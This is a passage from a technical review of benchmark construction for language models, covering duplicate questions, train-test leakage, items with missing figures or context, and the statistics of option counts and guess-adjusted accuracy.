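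Linking can chain together questions that have little in common, while the sequential method's result depends on the order of the questions in the file. Neither problem arises with exact fingerprints, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A also matches C.

Huang and colleagues merge reprints into the earliest version. Bordt and colleagues drop one of each matching pair at random, which avoids favouring old questions over new ones. For law or medicine, the newest copy is often a better choice, because a statute or treatment guideline may have changed since the first printing. A clean, complete copy should be chosen over a damaged one, whatever its date. If the copies have conflicting answer keys and nobody can determine the correct answer, the whole group should be removed.

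Yang and colleagues saved a file that links every original request to the one kept in its place, so a reviewer can undo a bad merge without rerunning the program. They also deliberately kept some duplicates as reference points for sorting requests into categories.

### How repeats change accuracy and its error bars

A repeated question counts once for every copy. If a test has 800 questions that appear once and 50 that appear four times, it has 1,000 rows. The 50 repeated questions are 6% of the 850 distinct questions but 20% of the scored rows. A model that gets 70% of the single questions and 90% of the repeated ones right scores 74.0% on the full file and 71.2% with one copy of each question.

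Duplicates also change the error bars. If a model gives the same answer to every copy of a question, four copies contain no more information than one. The effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted questions that would give the same precision.

Let question g appear m_g times, and let x_g be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. With n rows in total:

accuracy = (1 ÷ n) × Σ m_g × x_g

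If the questions are independent and each x_g has variance v, then:

variance of accuracy = (v ÷ n²) × Σ m_g²

A test of N separate questions has a variance of v ÷ N. Setting the two equal gives:

effective sample size = n² ÷ Σ m_g²

In the example, the 800 single questions contribute 800 × 1² = 800 to the sum, and the 50 questions that each appear four times contribute 50 × 4² = 800. The effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,600 = 625. An evaluator who uses 1,000 in the standard error formula gets an interval about 21% too narrow.

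The effective size is smaller than 850, the number of distinct questions. Keeping the copies gives 50 questions four times the weight of the others, so luck on those 50 moves the score more. Deleting the 150 extra rows therefore makes this score more precise, even though it shortens the test.

Models don't always answer copies alike, especially when the wording or option order differs. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of related questions, such as a set of duplicates. The formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

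clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄) × (s_j − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i and s_j are the model's scores on two different questions in the same cluster, and s̄ is its average score. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If the model gets both questions right or both wrong, the product is positive and the error grows. If answers within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving approximately the ordinary standard error. If the model answers every copy identically, the result matches the effective sample size above.

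For cases in between, the effective size is n² ÷ Σ m_g × (1 + (m_g − 1) × r), where r is the correlation between a model's scores on two copies. The table applies this formula to the example for a model with 80% accuracy.

| Version of the test | Correlation between copies | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 rows | 0 | 1,000 | 1.26 points |
| All 1,000 rows | 0.5 | 769 | 1.44 points |
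| All 1,000 rows | 1 | 625 | 1.60 points |
| One copy of each question | Not applicable | 850 | 1.37 points |

In this example, deleting the extra copies improves precision once the correlation is above about 0.3.

Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models on three tests whose questions are related but not duplicates. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one.

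The third test, MGSM, comes closest to duplication because it has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, whereas groups of ten perfect copies would give √10, or 3.16. The measured ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions and an effective size of about 700 questions out of 2,500. Keeping only one language would leave 250 questions, which would reduce precision as well as lose nine languages. It is therefore better to keep every version and cluster the errors.

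A comparison between two models needs the same correction, and Miller also gives a clustered formula for paired comparisons, which uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Evaluators can get a similar result by resampling whole groups, as Zhang and colleagues do when they draw each image together with all its captions and ratings.

Margalit and colleagues resampled questions individually and warn that this probably made their intervals too narrow. If copies of a question get the same score, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of distinct questions. In that case, with 346 distinct tasks among 420 questions, their intervals should be at least 10% wider.

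Clustering corrects the error bars but doesn't change the score. In the example with 50 repeated questions, the model would still score 74.0%.

### Copies that cross from training to test

Builders often divide a dataset into splits for training, tuning and the final test, and sometimes include a small pool of worked examples to put in the prompt. A question repeated within the test split gets extra weight in the score. If a test question also appears in another split, the model may have been given the answer in training or in the prompt.

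In TMMLU+, Huang and colleagues found that 136 of the 20,160 test items also appear word for word in another split, 22 of them in the training data and the rest in the tuning data or the pool of prompt examples. An evaluator who draws examples from that pool could show a model a question with its answer and then ask the same question. The 136 items are 0.67% of the test, so they can't raise a score by more than 0.67 points. That is too little to change most comparisons, though it could reorder two models that are nearly tied.

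If a scored question duplicates an example question, the prompt contains its answer, even when the example itself isn't scored. Lelièvre and colleagues removed duplicates first, then chose three example questions per subject and left them out of scoring. They could therefore be fairly confident that the prompt didn't contain the answer to a scored question.

Larger overlaps can have large effects, but not for every model. Zhang and colleagues studied learned captioning metrics, which are models trained on human ratings to judge how well a caption describes an image. Researchers test such a metric by using Kendall's tau to measure how closely its ranking of captions agrees with people's. Tau is reported here on a scale where 100 is the maximum.

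The team found that 68.4% of the ratings in the test set of one collection, Polaris, also appear in the training set of a later one, Spica. Half of them appear in the training set of a third collection, Nebula. The copies usually carry the same human scores, so a metric trained on either training set has been trained on the correct answers to most of the test samples copied into that set.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained two metrics, Pearl and DENEB, with and without the copied samples. Removing any training data can weaken a model, so they compared the change on the copied samples with the change on images that neither version had seen. Pearl gained 6.4 points on the copied samples and 1.2 on the unseen images, so about five points of the gain came from the copies.

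| | Pearl | DENEB |
|---|---|---|
| Training collection | Spica | Nebula |
| Share of Polaris test ratings in the training set | 68.4% | 50.2% |
| Times each copied caption appears in training | 6.4 on average | 1 |
| Gain specific to copied samples | 5.24 points | 0.33 points, not significant |
| Gap on copied samples during training | Grows from 2.5 to 10.4 points | Stays below 1 point |

A further control supports memorisation as the explanation for Pearl's advantage on the copied samples. When the researchers removed the same number of similar training samples but left the copies in, Pearl kept its whole advantage. The advantage also grew with every pass through the training data, while scores on the other test samples barely changed.

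Repetition explains part of the difference between the two metrics, because Spica stores a caption once for every person who rated it and Nebula stores only the average rating. The gain also depends on the type of model, since on the same Spica copies a simple linear model gained 2.1 points and a small neural network gained 8.4. An overlap count is therefore a reason to retrain or exclude a model, but evaluators can't use it to work out how many points to subtract.

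The measured overlap also depends on whether ratings or distinct items are counted. The overlap between Spica and Polaris covers 68.4% of the test ratings but only 32% of the distinct image-caption pairs, because the copied pairs have more ratings each.

This doesn't invalidate the scores first published for each metric, since its creators tested it on sets with almost no overlap. The problem arises when later papers compare metrics across collections. Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking a metric only if its training data contains no samples from the test. They remove copies from the training data, so the test stays the same for everyone else. But this removal lowered Pearl's score by about one point even on a benchmark with no copied samples.

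A captioning metric is trained on the same data several times, whereas a leaked question may appear only a few times among the billions of words used to train a language model, followed by months of training on other text. Bordt and colleagues tested the effect of such leaks by inserting benchmark questions into training data. A model with 774 million parameters scored 49% on questions left out of its training data and 65% on questions inserted four times. It was trained on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, a standard recommendation known as the Chinchilla rule.

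The effect can vanish with much more training data. Twelve copies of a question made no detectable difference for a smaller model trained on 15 times the recommended amount. In a third test, four copies raised the accuracy of OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, by 17 points on average, but most of that gain disappeared as the model continued training on other text.

These experiments show that a copy of a question in the training data doesn't prove that a score is inflated. They used exact copies and models far smaller than today's leading ones, so they don't show how quickly a frontier model forgets a leaked question. A copy in the prompt is a more direct problem, because the model can use the answer without having to remember it from training.

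Bordt and colleagues had to remove near-duplicates before running their experiments, because inserting one question into the training data might have taught the model another that they meant to keep unseen. PIQA, a test of practical common sense, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". ARC-Easy and MMLU each have a question whose answer is that waves transfer energy. Searching within a single benchmark would miss this second pair, so an evaluator who trains on one test and reports results on another has to search for duplicates across both.

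### When repetition might be meaningful

Examiners may repeat a question because its topic is important. If every teacher should know how to respond to a struggling reader, a question about it could reasonably appear every year. Removing the repeats would give a central topic no more weight than an obscure one. The benchmark would also stop reflecting how often candidates see each question, because each distinct question would count only once.

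The second point is correct whatever the examiners' motives. In the earlier example, both scores are right, but they support different claims. The 74.0% estimates how often the model correctly answers a question drawn at random from the printed papers, and the 71.2% estimates how often it does so when the question is drawn from the list of distinct ones.

The first point is harder to defend, because examiners have other reasons to reuse questions. Writing new ones costs money, and old ones help an examination board compare difficulty between years. Chile's education ministry announced that it would reuse questions, but Lelièvre and colleagues found no further details. A sudden drop in the number of important topics in teaching is unlikely to explain why most of the 2020 questions were repeats. In Taiwan, questions recur across examination categories as well as years, so a question can appear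 many times simply because the exams for several professions are similar.

Repetition in machine-written tests is even less likely to indicate importance. In the set that Margalit and colleagues collected, 38% of the reasoning questions were redundant, compared with 2% of the creative ones. They kept every question so that the set would reflect the questions the models generated. The models tended to generate the same well-known problems, which are probably common in their training data. Giving those problems extra weight rewards models for being familiar with them.

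Keeping one copy of each question is therefore the better default for comparing what models know. The benchmark's builder can record how many copies each question had, so that anyone who wants the original weights can restore them and use the effective sample size for the error bars. To support a claim that a model would pass a particular exam, the evaluator should score whole past exams, including repeated questions, and compare each result with the pass mark.

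## Items with missing fields, figures or context

A test question can be impossible to answer because part of it is missing. How to check for this depends on how the part was lost.

| What is missing | How the record looks | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A stem, option or key | A field is empty | A program tests every required field |
| Text or a key that extraction lost or moved | Fields may be full but hold the wrong content | Compare question counts with the source, and read a sample beside the original pages |
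| A figure, table, passage or earlier question | Every field is full and correct | Search stems for references to other material, then read the suspects and a sample of the rest |

### Empty fields

Empty fields are the easiest defect to find. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models turn written planning problems into programs that a solver can run. One of their data files has 130 rows, two of which contain neither a question nor an answer. They left both out of the evaluation. If no model can earn a point on those rows, keeping them would cap every score at 98.5%.

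A faulty check for missing fields can delete valid questions. Some benchmarks number their options from 0, so an answer key of 0 means the first option, but Python and several other programming languages treat 0 as false. A program that counts any false value as a missing key would delete every question whose answer is the first option, or about a quarter of a typical four-option test. Some file readers also treat "None" and "NA" as blanks, although "None" can be a real option.

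Builders also have to decide which fields an item needs. For *FinExam-10K*, a test based on practice material for two finance qualifications, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 15,199 records and dropped every one that lacked an explanation of its answer. The explanations gave the team's reviewers something to check the answer keys against, although a model can answer a question, and a program can score it, without an explanation. The rule removed 0.5% of the records for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams and 34% of those for the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) exams.

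### Text and keys damaged in extraction

A PDF file stores the positions of characters on a page, so a program has to work out which text belongs to which question. Huang and colleagues describe several problems they had doing this with Taiwan's examination papers. The papers label options with circled markers that the files store as private codes. Ordinary extraction turns these codes into blank boxes, so the team had to map each one to its letter. A program can also misread a statute number or a drug dose in a stem as the start of a new question, so the team required question numbers to increase through the paper. Incomplete parsing accounted for 2,002 of the 2,191 examination papers they could not use.

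The one-cell slip in reading the answer grids could have done the most damage. The file doesn't store the grid cells in question order, and the first answer in a row is often joined to the row's label. Suppose the correct keys for five questions are C, A, D, B and A. If the program slips by one cell, questions 2 to 5 get C, A, D and B. The overall share of each letter hardly changes, but a model that answered every question correctly would match the shifted keys only about a quarter of the time.

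Huang and colleagues solved this by using coordinates on the page to match keys to questions. Where a paper has no reprinted questions to compare, builders can look for shifted keys by calculating a strong model's accuracy on each paper. If the model scores 85% on most papers and 25% on one, builders should check that paper's PDF. The overall score wouldn't reveal the problem, because one shifted paper of average size among 11,621 would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points.

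Scripts and human readers catch different extraction errors. For *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both to build a test from Japan's licensing exams for 11 health professions. Their scripts checked for missing fields, repeated identifiers, malformed option labels and missing image files. Reviewers compared the records with the source PDFs to find misread characters, options in the wrong order and images attached to the wrong question.

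### Complete records that depend on something else

A record can be unanswerable even if it has a clear stem, four options and the right key. One question in Taiwan's exams asks which syndrome "this spinal-cord injury patient" has. The official answer is Brown-Séquard syndrome in one exam paper and central cord syndrome in another, presumably because each paper described a different patient just before the question, and the item includes neither description.

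A text search can find many references to missing images. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a search of MedMisBench, a test of how misleading claims affect models' medical answers. Phrases such as "Figure A", "see image" and "(shown)" appeared in 590 of 8,627 question stems, or 6.8%. The questions came from text-only datasets that had already lost the images.

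A question that refers to an image may still be answerable without it. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) flagged 108 of the 1,273 test questions in MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, as possibly missing visual material. They didn't check whether the images were necessary. Dropping all 108 questions changed the models' scores by between −0.04 and +1.08 points.

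Judging by the published scores, models could answer most of the flagged questions from the text alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate model in the comparison, got about 104 of the 108 right without seeing an image. JEV, a cheaper model built to choose among given options, got about 86 right, or 80%, compared with 89% on the other questions. Some stems probably describe in words what the image showed. The models may also have memorised some answers, because MedQA is public. Deleting every flagged question would therefore remove many that can still be answered without the image.

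Builders who have the images can test directly whether questions depend on them. Xun and colleagues gave models each image question twice, once with its images and once without. For the commercial models, removing the images lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on questions for physicians and by 39.8 points on questions for public health nurses. Someone with only the text has to read the questions instead.

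### How a figure filter missed a quarter of its targets

OpenTWBench's first filters deleted some valid questions and missed some defective ones. The Chinese character for "figure" (圖) is also the first character of a word for "books" (圖書), so searching for it deleted library-science questions about classifying books. Huang and colleagues narrowed the rule to phrases that refer to a figure, such as "the figure below".

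The filter for questions in English had a similar error. Two early versions wrongly deleted 18,634 Taiwanese medical questions that were in Chinese but had English terms in their options. The final version checks only the stem.

The narrowed figure rule removed 6,113 items but missed others. The team considered the problem solved until low scores in some subjects led them to the missed questions. One asked for the name of a muscle marked with an asterisk in a figure. Others described a waveform or an ultrasound image and asked what it showed.

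In its second review, the team withdrew 2,180 items from 97 of the 148 subjects. Of these items, 85.8% referred to a figure, 7.0% continued an earlier question, and the rest needed a missing table, passage or attachment.

The second review therefore found about 1,870 more figure questions. The first rule had caught at most about 77% of the figure questions (6,113 of at least 7,983). The share could be lower, because the second review may also have missed some, and some of the 6,113 may not have needed their figures.

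Wrongly kept questions are harder to count than wrongly deleted ones. Any good questions that a rule deletes are among the removed items, so a reviewer can estimate the error rate by reading a few hundred of those. The defective questions it misses are scattered through the published test. In OpenTWBench, they made up less than 1% of the published items. A reviewer who read 300 published items at random would expect to find two or three, and would find none about 8% of the time.

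A benchmark builder can make it easier to find questions with missing material by searching in two steps. A loose rule first flags possible cases without deleting them, and a person or model then decides which questions need the missing material. Reading extra questions from image-heavy or low-scoring subjects helps to find those the rule misses.

### How far missing context moves scores

OpenTWBench's second review removed too few items to change an overall score much. Qwen3.8-27B, the model the team ran on the full test, scored 82.19% on the remaining items. Removing the others would have raised its score by 0.7 points if it had got them all wrong, and by about 0.5 points if it had guessed a quarter of them right.

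Scores for individual subjects could change much more. Dentistry lost 277 items, electronics 166 and diagnostic radiology 142. In a subject with 2,000 questions, 277 would be almost 14% of the total. A model that scored 25% on those 277 and 80% on the rest would gain 7.6 points when the builder removed them.

*FinExam-10K* has a much larger share of incomplete questions. Finance exams often put several questions under one case description or table, and many questions lost this material when the sets were split into separate records. Lin and colleagues restored the missing material where they could, but still flagged 2,573 of the 10,198 final questions as incomplete. Every record has a stem, options, a key and an explanation, so a check for empty fields would not detect the incomplete questions.

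The table gives accuracy for five of the 17 models. The accuracy on incomplete questions is calculated from the other two scores.

| Model | All questions | Complete questions | Incomplete questions | Gain from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.3% | 96.0% | 54% | 10.7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.8% | 85.9% | 46% | 10.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.9% | 86.0% | 38% | 12.2 points |
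| Hawkish-8B | 52.3% | 56.5% | 40% | 4.2 points |
| Fin-R1-7B | 51.5% | 59.0% | 30% | 7.4 points |

Chance level is between 25% and 33%, because CFA questions have three options and FRM questions have four. The best model did much better than chance even on incomplete questions, so some of these questions must be partly answerable from what remains or from memory. The rankings barely changed (correlation 0.988), but GPT-5.5 rose from tenth to eighth and the two weakest models swapped places.

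The ten-point gain may overstate the effect of missing context. If some flagged questions were complete but difficult, removing them raised scores by making the test easier. The team flagged incomplete questions after the models had answered them, and rechecked by hand every question that most models had failed. They had earlier audited 90 questions by hand, 30 at each of three difficulty levels. Scaled up to the whole test, that audit suggests about 1,400 incomplete questions, but the team flagged 2,573. The flagged shares of medium and hard questions are both above the audit's 95% confidence intervals.

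Missing context also reversed a comparison between two parts of the test. Lin and colleagues published about half the questions and kept the rest secret. On the full test, the models averaged 4.6 points lower on the public questions than on the secret ones. On complete questions alone, they averaged 2.2 points higher on the public ones, because a third of the public questions were incomplete, compared with 17% of the secret ones. Evaluators often treat higher scores on public questions as a sign of memorisation, but the 2.2-point gap is only weak evidence of it because the two parts also contain different mixes of exams.

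### Repairing optimisation problems

Missing information can lower measured accuracy more when an item has no answer options, because a model has little chance of guessing correctly. For *OptiMind*, Zhang and colleagues had optimisation experts review three benchmarks four times over a month. The problems ask for things like the cheapest delivery plan, and each has a number as its reference answer. An item could have more than one kind of error.

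| Benchmark | Items with any error | Missing data | Wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Mamo-Complex | 51% | 7% | 20% |
| OptMATH | 41% | 29% | 6% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored between 40% and 60% on the original benchmarks and between 70% and 90% on the corrected ones, using the same answering method. Missing data can't explain the whole rise, since IndustryOR had none. The main *OptiMind* results also leave out OptMATH's nonlinear problems, which may explain part of the change on that benchmark.

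Missing data could have had a large effect on measured accuracy in OptMATH, where 29% of the items were incomplete. If a model got none of those items right before they were repaired and 80% right afterwards, its score would rise by 23 points. On a four-option test, the model would already get about a quarter of them right by guessing, so the same repair would add only 16 points.

Many incomplete problems included only part of a table of numbers. One gave the cost of assigning an aircraft to each of two routes, then had "and so on" in place of the other costs. Another asked for a factory schedule but omitted which machine each job needed. The team noticed that OpenAI's reasoning models invented plausible values for the missing data when writing solutions. The team copied those values into the questions and had people check the result.

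This repair creates a new question with a new answer. That is acceptable when testing whether a model can set up an optimisation problem, because any plausible delivery costs will do. It would be a bad repair for a medical question, where an invented X-ray finding could change the diagnosis. Lin and colleagues refused to invent missing evidence for their finance questions and restored only what they could recover from the source.

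Different repairs of the same benchmark can also produce different scores. GPT-OSS-20B scored 66% on the *OptiMind* version of IndustryOR, but between 54% and 63% on three versions that other groups had cleaned. The versions may differ in which problems they keep as well as in how they repair them. Any report of a score on a repaired benchmark therefore needs to name the version.

### What deletion costs

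Removing questions with figures shrinks some exams much more than others. In the part of *JMed48k* that Xun and colleagues used for scoring, questions with images make up 4.3% of the nursing exams and 43.8% of the dentistry exams. The next table shows how removing them would affect GPT-5's scores. The scores for all questions are weighted averages of the two published scores.

| Exam | Text questions | Image questions | All questions | Gain from deleting image questions |
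|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 96.2% | 78.4% | 95.4% | 0.8 points |
| Dentist | 92.9% | 69.3% | 82.6% | 10.3 points |

The ten-point rise in dentistry would come from dropping questions about X-rays, photographs and diagrams, which GPT-5 answers less accurately. These questions were not broken, since the model had the images. A benchmark builder should report how many questions each subject loses, because a single total for a test of many professions would not show that one of them had lost nearly half its questions.

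Deleting questions also invalidates comparisons with human candidates, because an exam's pass mark applies to the whole exam, including the questions with pictures. A model that scores above the mark on the text questions alone might not have passed the full exam. Xun and colleagues include both text and image questions when they compare models with official pass marks. A benchmark builder who has to remove questions could compare the model with people on the remaining ones, but would need the candidates' results for each question.

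When a test is small enough to read in full, the losses can be much smaller. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) describes a review of all 440 questions from four exam papers in electrical and computer engineering. The reviewers removed only seven, each with an ambiguous or incomplete statement or figure in the printed booklet. They kept the other questions with figures and reported how many each subject had. They decided what to remove before running any model, so a model's mistakes couldn't influence their choices.

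### Restoring the missing material

Restoring the missing material keeps the question in the benchmark and preserves coverage of the subject. A builder can copy a shared passage into every question that needs it, or join a follow-up question to the one before it. If questions share a passage, the standard errors on accuracy need to be clustered by passage.

The builder has to keep the image file for each figure and link it to its question. *VisTW* (2025), a Taiwanese benchmark for models that read images, has 3,795 exam-style questions with pictures in 21 subjects. Models that accept only text can't take this kind of test. It also measures two abilities at once. On a medical question, for example, a model may fail because it misreads a scan or because it doesn't know the disease. Reporting text and image questions separately, as Xun and colleagues do, makes it easier to tell where a model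 is weak.

Some missing material can't be restored. Japan's health ministry withholds certain exam images, such as portraits of patients, usually because of privacy or rights. Xun and colleagues record that each of these images existed but leave them out of their analysis by image type. When material is lost, the benchmark's builder can exclude the affected questions and publish a list of them, as Huang and colleagues did, or flag the questions and report scores with and without them, as Lin and colleagues did. The score without them better measures how well a model reasons from the information it receives.

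## Keeping only items with a fixed number of options

Benchmark builders also delete complete, answerable questions because they have the wrong number of options. MMLU-CF kept only questions with four options. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024), a test of Indian languages and culture built from more than 1,500 competitive exams, excluded questions with more than four. A fifth option doesn't make a question defective, so the case for these rules depends on what a uniform option count makes easier and what the deleted questions would have contributed.

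### What a single option count makes easier

The main benefit is a single chance level. A model that picks at random scores 1/k on average when every question has k options. When the number varies, the chance level is the mean of 1/k over all n items:

chance level = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (1 ÷ k_i)

A test with 600 four-option, 300 five-option and 100 three-option questions has a chance level of 24.3%. The average number of options isn't enough to calculate it. If half the questions have two options and half have ten, the average is six, which suggests a chance level of 16.7%, but the actual level is 30%. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,554 questions for *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, with two to ten options each and an average of 5.82. That range and average are compatible with any chance level from about 17% to 31%.

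A fixed count also simplifies the scoring program. When testing models on four-option questions for *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) raised the output probabilities of the letters A to D so that the model would give a valid answer. Five-option questions need E as well. For *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) dropped questions that didn't have exactly four options from ARC, a school science test, which let them treat every invalid answer as a random guess worth 0.25 points.

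A few lines of code can handle varying letters and credits, but differences in chance level matter more because they change the meaning of a score. An accuracy of 30% is barely above chance with four options (25%) and three times chance with ten (10%).

### Guess-adjusted accuracy

Guess-adjusted accuracy puts tests with different chance levels on one scale. It assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses uniformly among all k options. If the model knows a share c of the answers, it gets those right plus one in k of the rest:

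a = c + (1 − c) × (1/k)

Solving for c gives the adjusted score:

c = (a − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

A model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions has an adjusted score of (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60%. With ten options, 64% accuracy gives (0.64 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, also 60%. Accuracy below chance gives a negative adjusted score. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's 17.59% on the four-option KMMLU-Redux becomes −9.9%.

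When every question has the same number of options, adjusting accuracy for guessing doesn't change the ranking of models or the statistical significance of their differences. It multiplies the gaps between models and the standard errors of those gaps by the same factor, which is 1.33 for four options and 1.11 for ten.

### Partial knowledge

Models often know enough to eliminate some options. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and can always rule out two distractors on the other questions. It guesses right on half of those, so its accuracy is 70% and its adjusted score is 60%. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest gets the same two scores.

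The wrong answers that models choose are good evidence against uniform guessing. If models guessed uniformly whenever they didn't know the answer, their choices among the distractors would contain no information about ability. Fei and colleagues estimated models' abilities from their wrong answers alone, using 189 models in all, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the one based on full information. They ran the models without step-by-step reasoning, so the pattern may differ for models that reason before answering.

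A model can also choose the right option without ruling out the others. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports that models sometimes label other options correct as well as the one they selected. The know-or-guess assumption does not cover a model that selects the right answer but would also label a wrong one correct.

A preference for one position causes less error in the formula if the correct answers are spread evenly across positions. A model that answers B whenever it doesn't know isn't guessing uniformly, but it still gets a quarter of those questions right on a balanced four-option test. Position effects also seem modest on average. When Fei and colleagues removed them from their statistical model, its accuracy at predicting right and wrong answers fell only from 83.95% to 83.82%.

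### Answering from the options alone

Models can score above chance without seeing the question. In their 2024 experiments, Balepur and colleagues gave four open models only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. The difference in style may have revealed the correct answers. The team found no strong evidence that the models had memorised the tests.

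Newer models can also score well above chance when they see only the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found this for all 12 models they tested, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC without the questions.

Some of this success comes from knowledge of the subject. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question correctly. On ARC, models' guesses at the missing question matched the original 83% of the time when they then chose the right answer, but only 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. These figures come from the models' written reasoning, which may not fully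 reflect how they reached their answers.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter test for shortcuts. It flags an item only if models choose the right answer from the options alone and their guess at the question doesn't match the original. GPT-5's judgments agreed with human labels on 82% of the items checked, so the method is useful for finding items that may contain shortcuts but too error-prone for deleting them automatically.

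Training can increase a model's accuracy when it sees only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. Correcting a raw score of 70% for guessing would give 60% with a guessing rate of 25%, but 51% with a rate of 39%.

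That correction would probably be too large. The 39% includes questions that a model could also answer from knowledge, so it isn't the success rate on questions the model couldn't otherwise answer. A model given the question doesn't have to use the cues in the options. It is better to report options-only accuracy beside the main score than to subtract it.

### Common terms and the random-guess baseline

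Correct answers may also be more common in text than distractors. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested this on factual questions from two university courses and SciQ, a public science test. For each question, they searched Wikipedia for the five passages closest in meaning to the combined options, leaving out the stem. They assigned each passage to the option it most resembled and counted the option with the most passages as the most prevalent.

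The table shows how often the most common option was correct in the sets with human-written distractors. The standard errors are calculated from the chance level and the number of questions.

| Question set | Questions | Chance level | Accuracy of choosing the most prevalent option | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology, three options | 319 | 33.3% | 34.2% | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
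| Biopsychology, four options | 278 | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Immunopharmacology | 489 | 25.0% | 27.4% | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| SciQ | 939 | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.0 points | 1.4 points |

Only the SciQ gain is far larger than chance could produce. SciQ's distractors came from crowd workers, who were generally not subject experts and could accept suggestions from a small model. The university questions, which experts wrote, contain a weaker cue or none. The result also depends on the text collection. Correct answers were not consistently more prevalent in BEIR, a broader collection that includes news and forum posts.

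Zotos and colleagues question whether random guessing is the right baseline for language models, which learn from text where some terms are much more common than others. Their results support the narrower claim that a rule with no access to the question can beat 1/k on some tests, but they didn't test whether language models use this rule. If a model's guesses were right 34% of the time on SciQ, correcting for guessing would reduce a raw score of 70% to 55%, instead of the 60% obtained with 1/k. A benchmark builder can still use 1/k as a reference point, but a score slightly above it isn't good evidence of knowledge.

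### Dropping items with other option counts

The simplest way to keep the number of options fixed is to delete every question that has more or fewer. This can remove a whole exam, because exams usually give every question the same number of options. For example, a four-option rule would delete every CFA question from FinExam-10K and leave only the FRM questions.

The university questions that Zotos and colleagues used show a less extreme version of the problem. Different authors wrote the three-option and four-option biopsychology questions, so a four-option rule would delete 53% of the biopsychology questions, including all those by the first group. All the immunopharmacology questions have four options, so biopsychology's share of the two courses would fall from 55% to 36%. If a model scored 90% on biopsychology and 70% on immunopharmacology, its overall score would drop by 3.7 points,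 although the remaining questions would be unchanged.

A large pool of questions makes it easier to rebalance subjects after filtering. Zhao and colleagues balanced MMLU-CF's subjects when they sampled from the questions that had passed the four-option rule. Their sampling could not restore topics that appeared only in questions without four options.

A smaller pool can leave some subjects with too few questions to sample from. *MILU* covers 41 subjects in 11 languages, and some subjects had fewer than 100 questions in some languages. Verma and colleagues made up the shortfall by having GPT-4o translate questions from the English set. Translations make up 25% of the finished test, but 83% of the Punjabi questions and less than 1% of the Hindi ones. The option rule may have caused only a small part of this shortage. The team applied it while collecting the questions and didn't publish how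 many questions it excluded from each subject.

Builders can also correct the balance by weighting the remaining subjects to match the original mix, provided that every subject still has enough questions.

### Deleting a distractor

A builder can keep a five-option question in a four-option benchmark by deleting one distractor. This preserves subject coverage but makes the question easier, by an amount that depends on which distractor is deleted.

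The nominal response model, a statistical model from educational testing that Fei and colleagues adapted, gives a way to estimate the effect. The probability that a test-taker with ability θ chooses option k is:

p_k = exp(a_k × θ + c_k) ÷ Σ exp(a_j × θ + c_j)

Here c_k is the option's basic appeal, and a_k is how much its appeal changes with ability. The sum covers all the options, so deleting one removes its term. The probabilities of the remaining options keep the same proportions to each other.

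Suppose 100 models of similar ability answer a five-option question. Sixty choose the correct answer, and the distractors attract 25, 10, 4 and 1.

| Deleted distractor | Models that chose it | Expected accuracy with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 25 | 80.0% |
| Second | 10 | 66.7% |
| Third | 4 | 62.5% |
| Least popular | 1 | 60.6% |

Deleting a distractor at random would give 67.4% on average. The know-or-guess formula predicts only 62.5%, because it assumes that all four distractors are equally likely to be chosen. Deleting the least popular one keeps the difficulty closest to the original, but the builder needs answers from many models or people to identify it. Using one model's answers would be unfair, since removing the distractors that model chose would raise its score more than other models' scores.

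Deleting an option can also create a shortcut. If two of five options are drinks, one of them correct, and the builder deletes the other, the correct answer becomes the only drink on the list.

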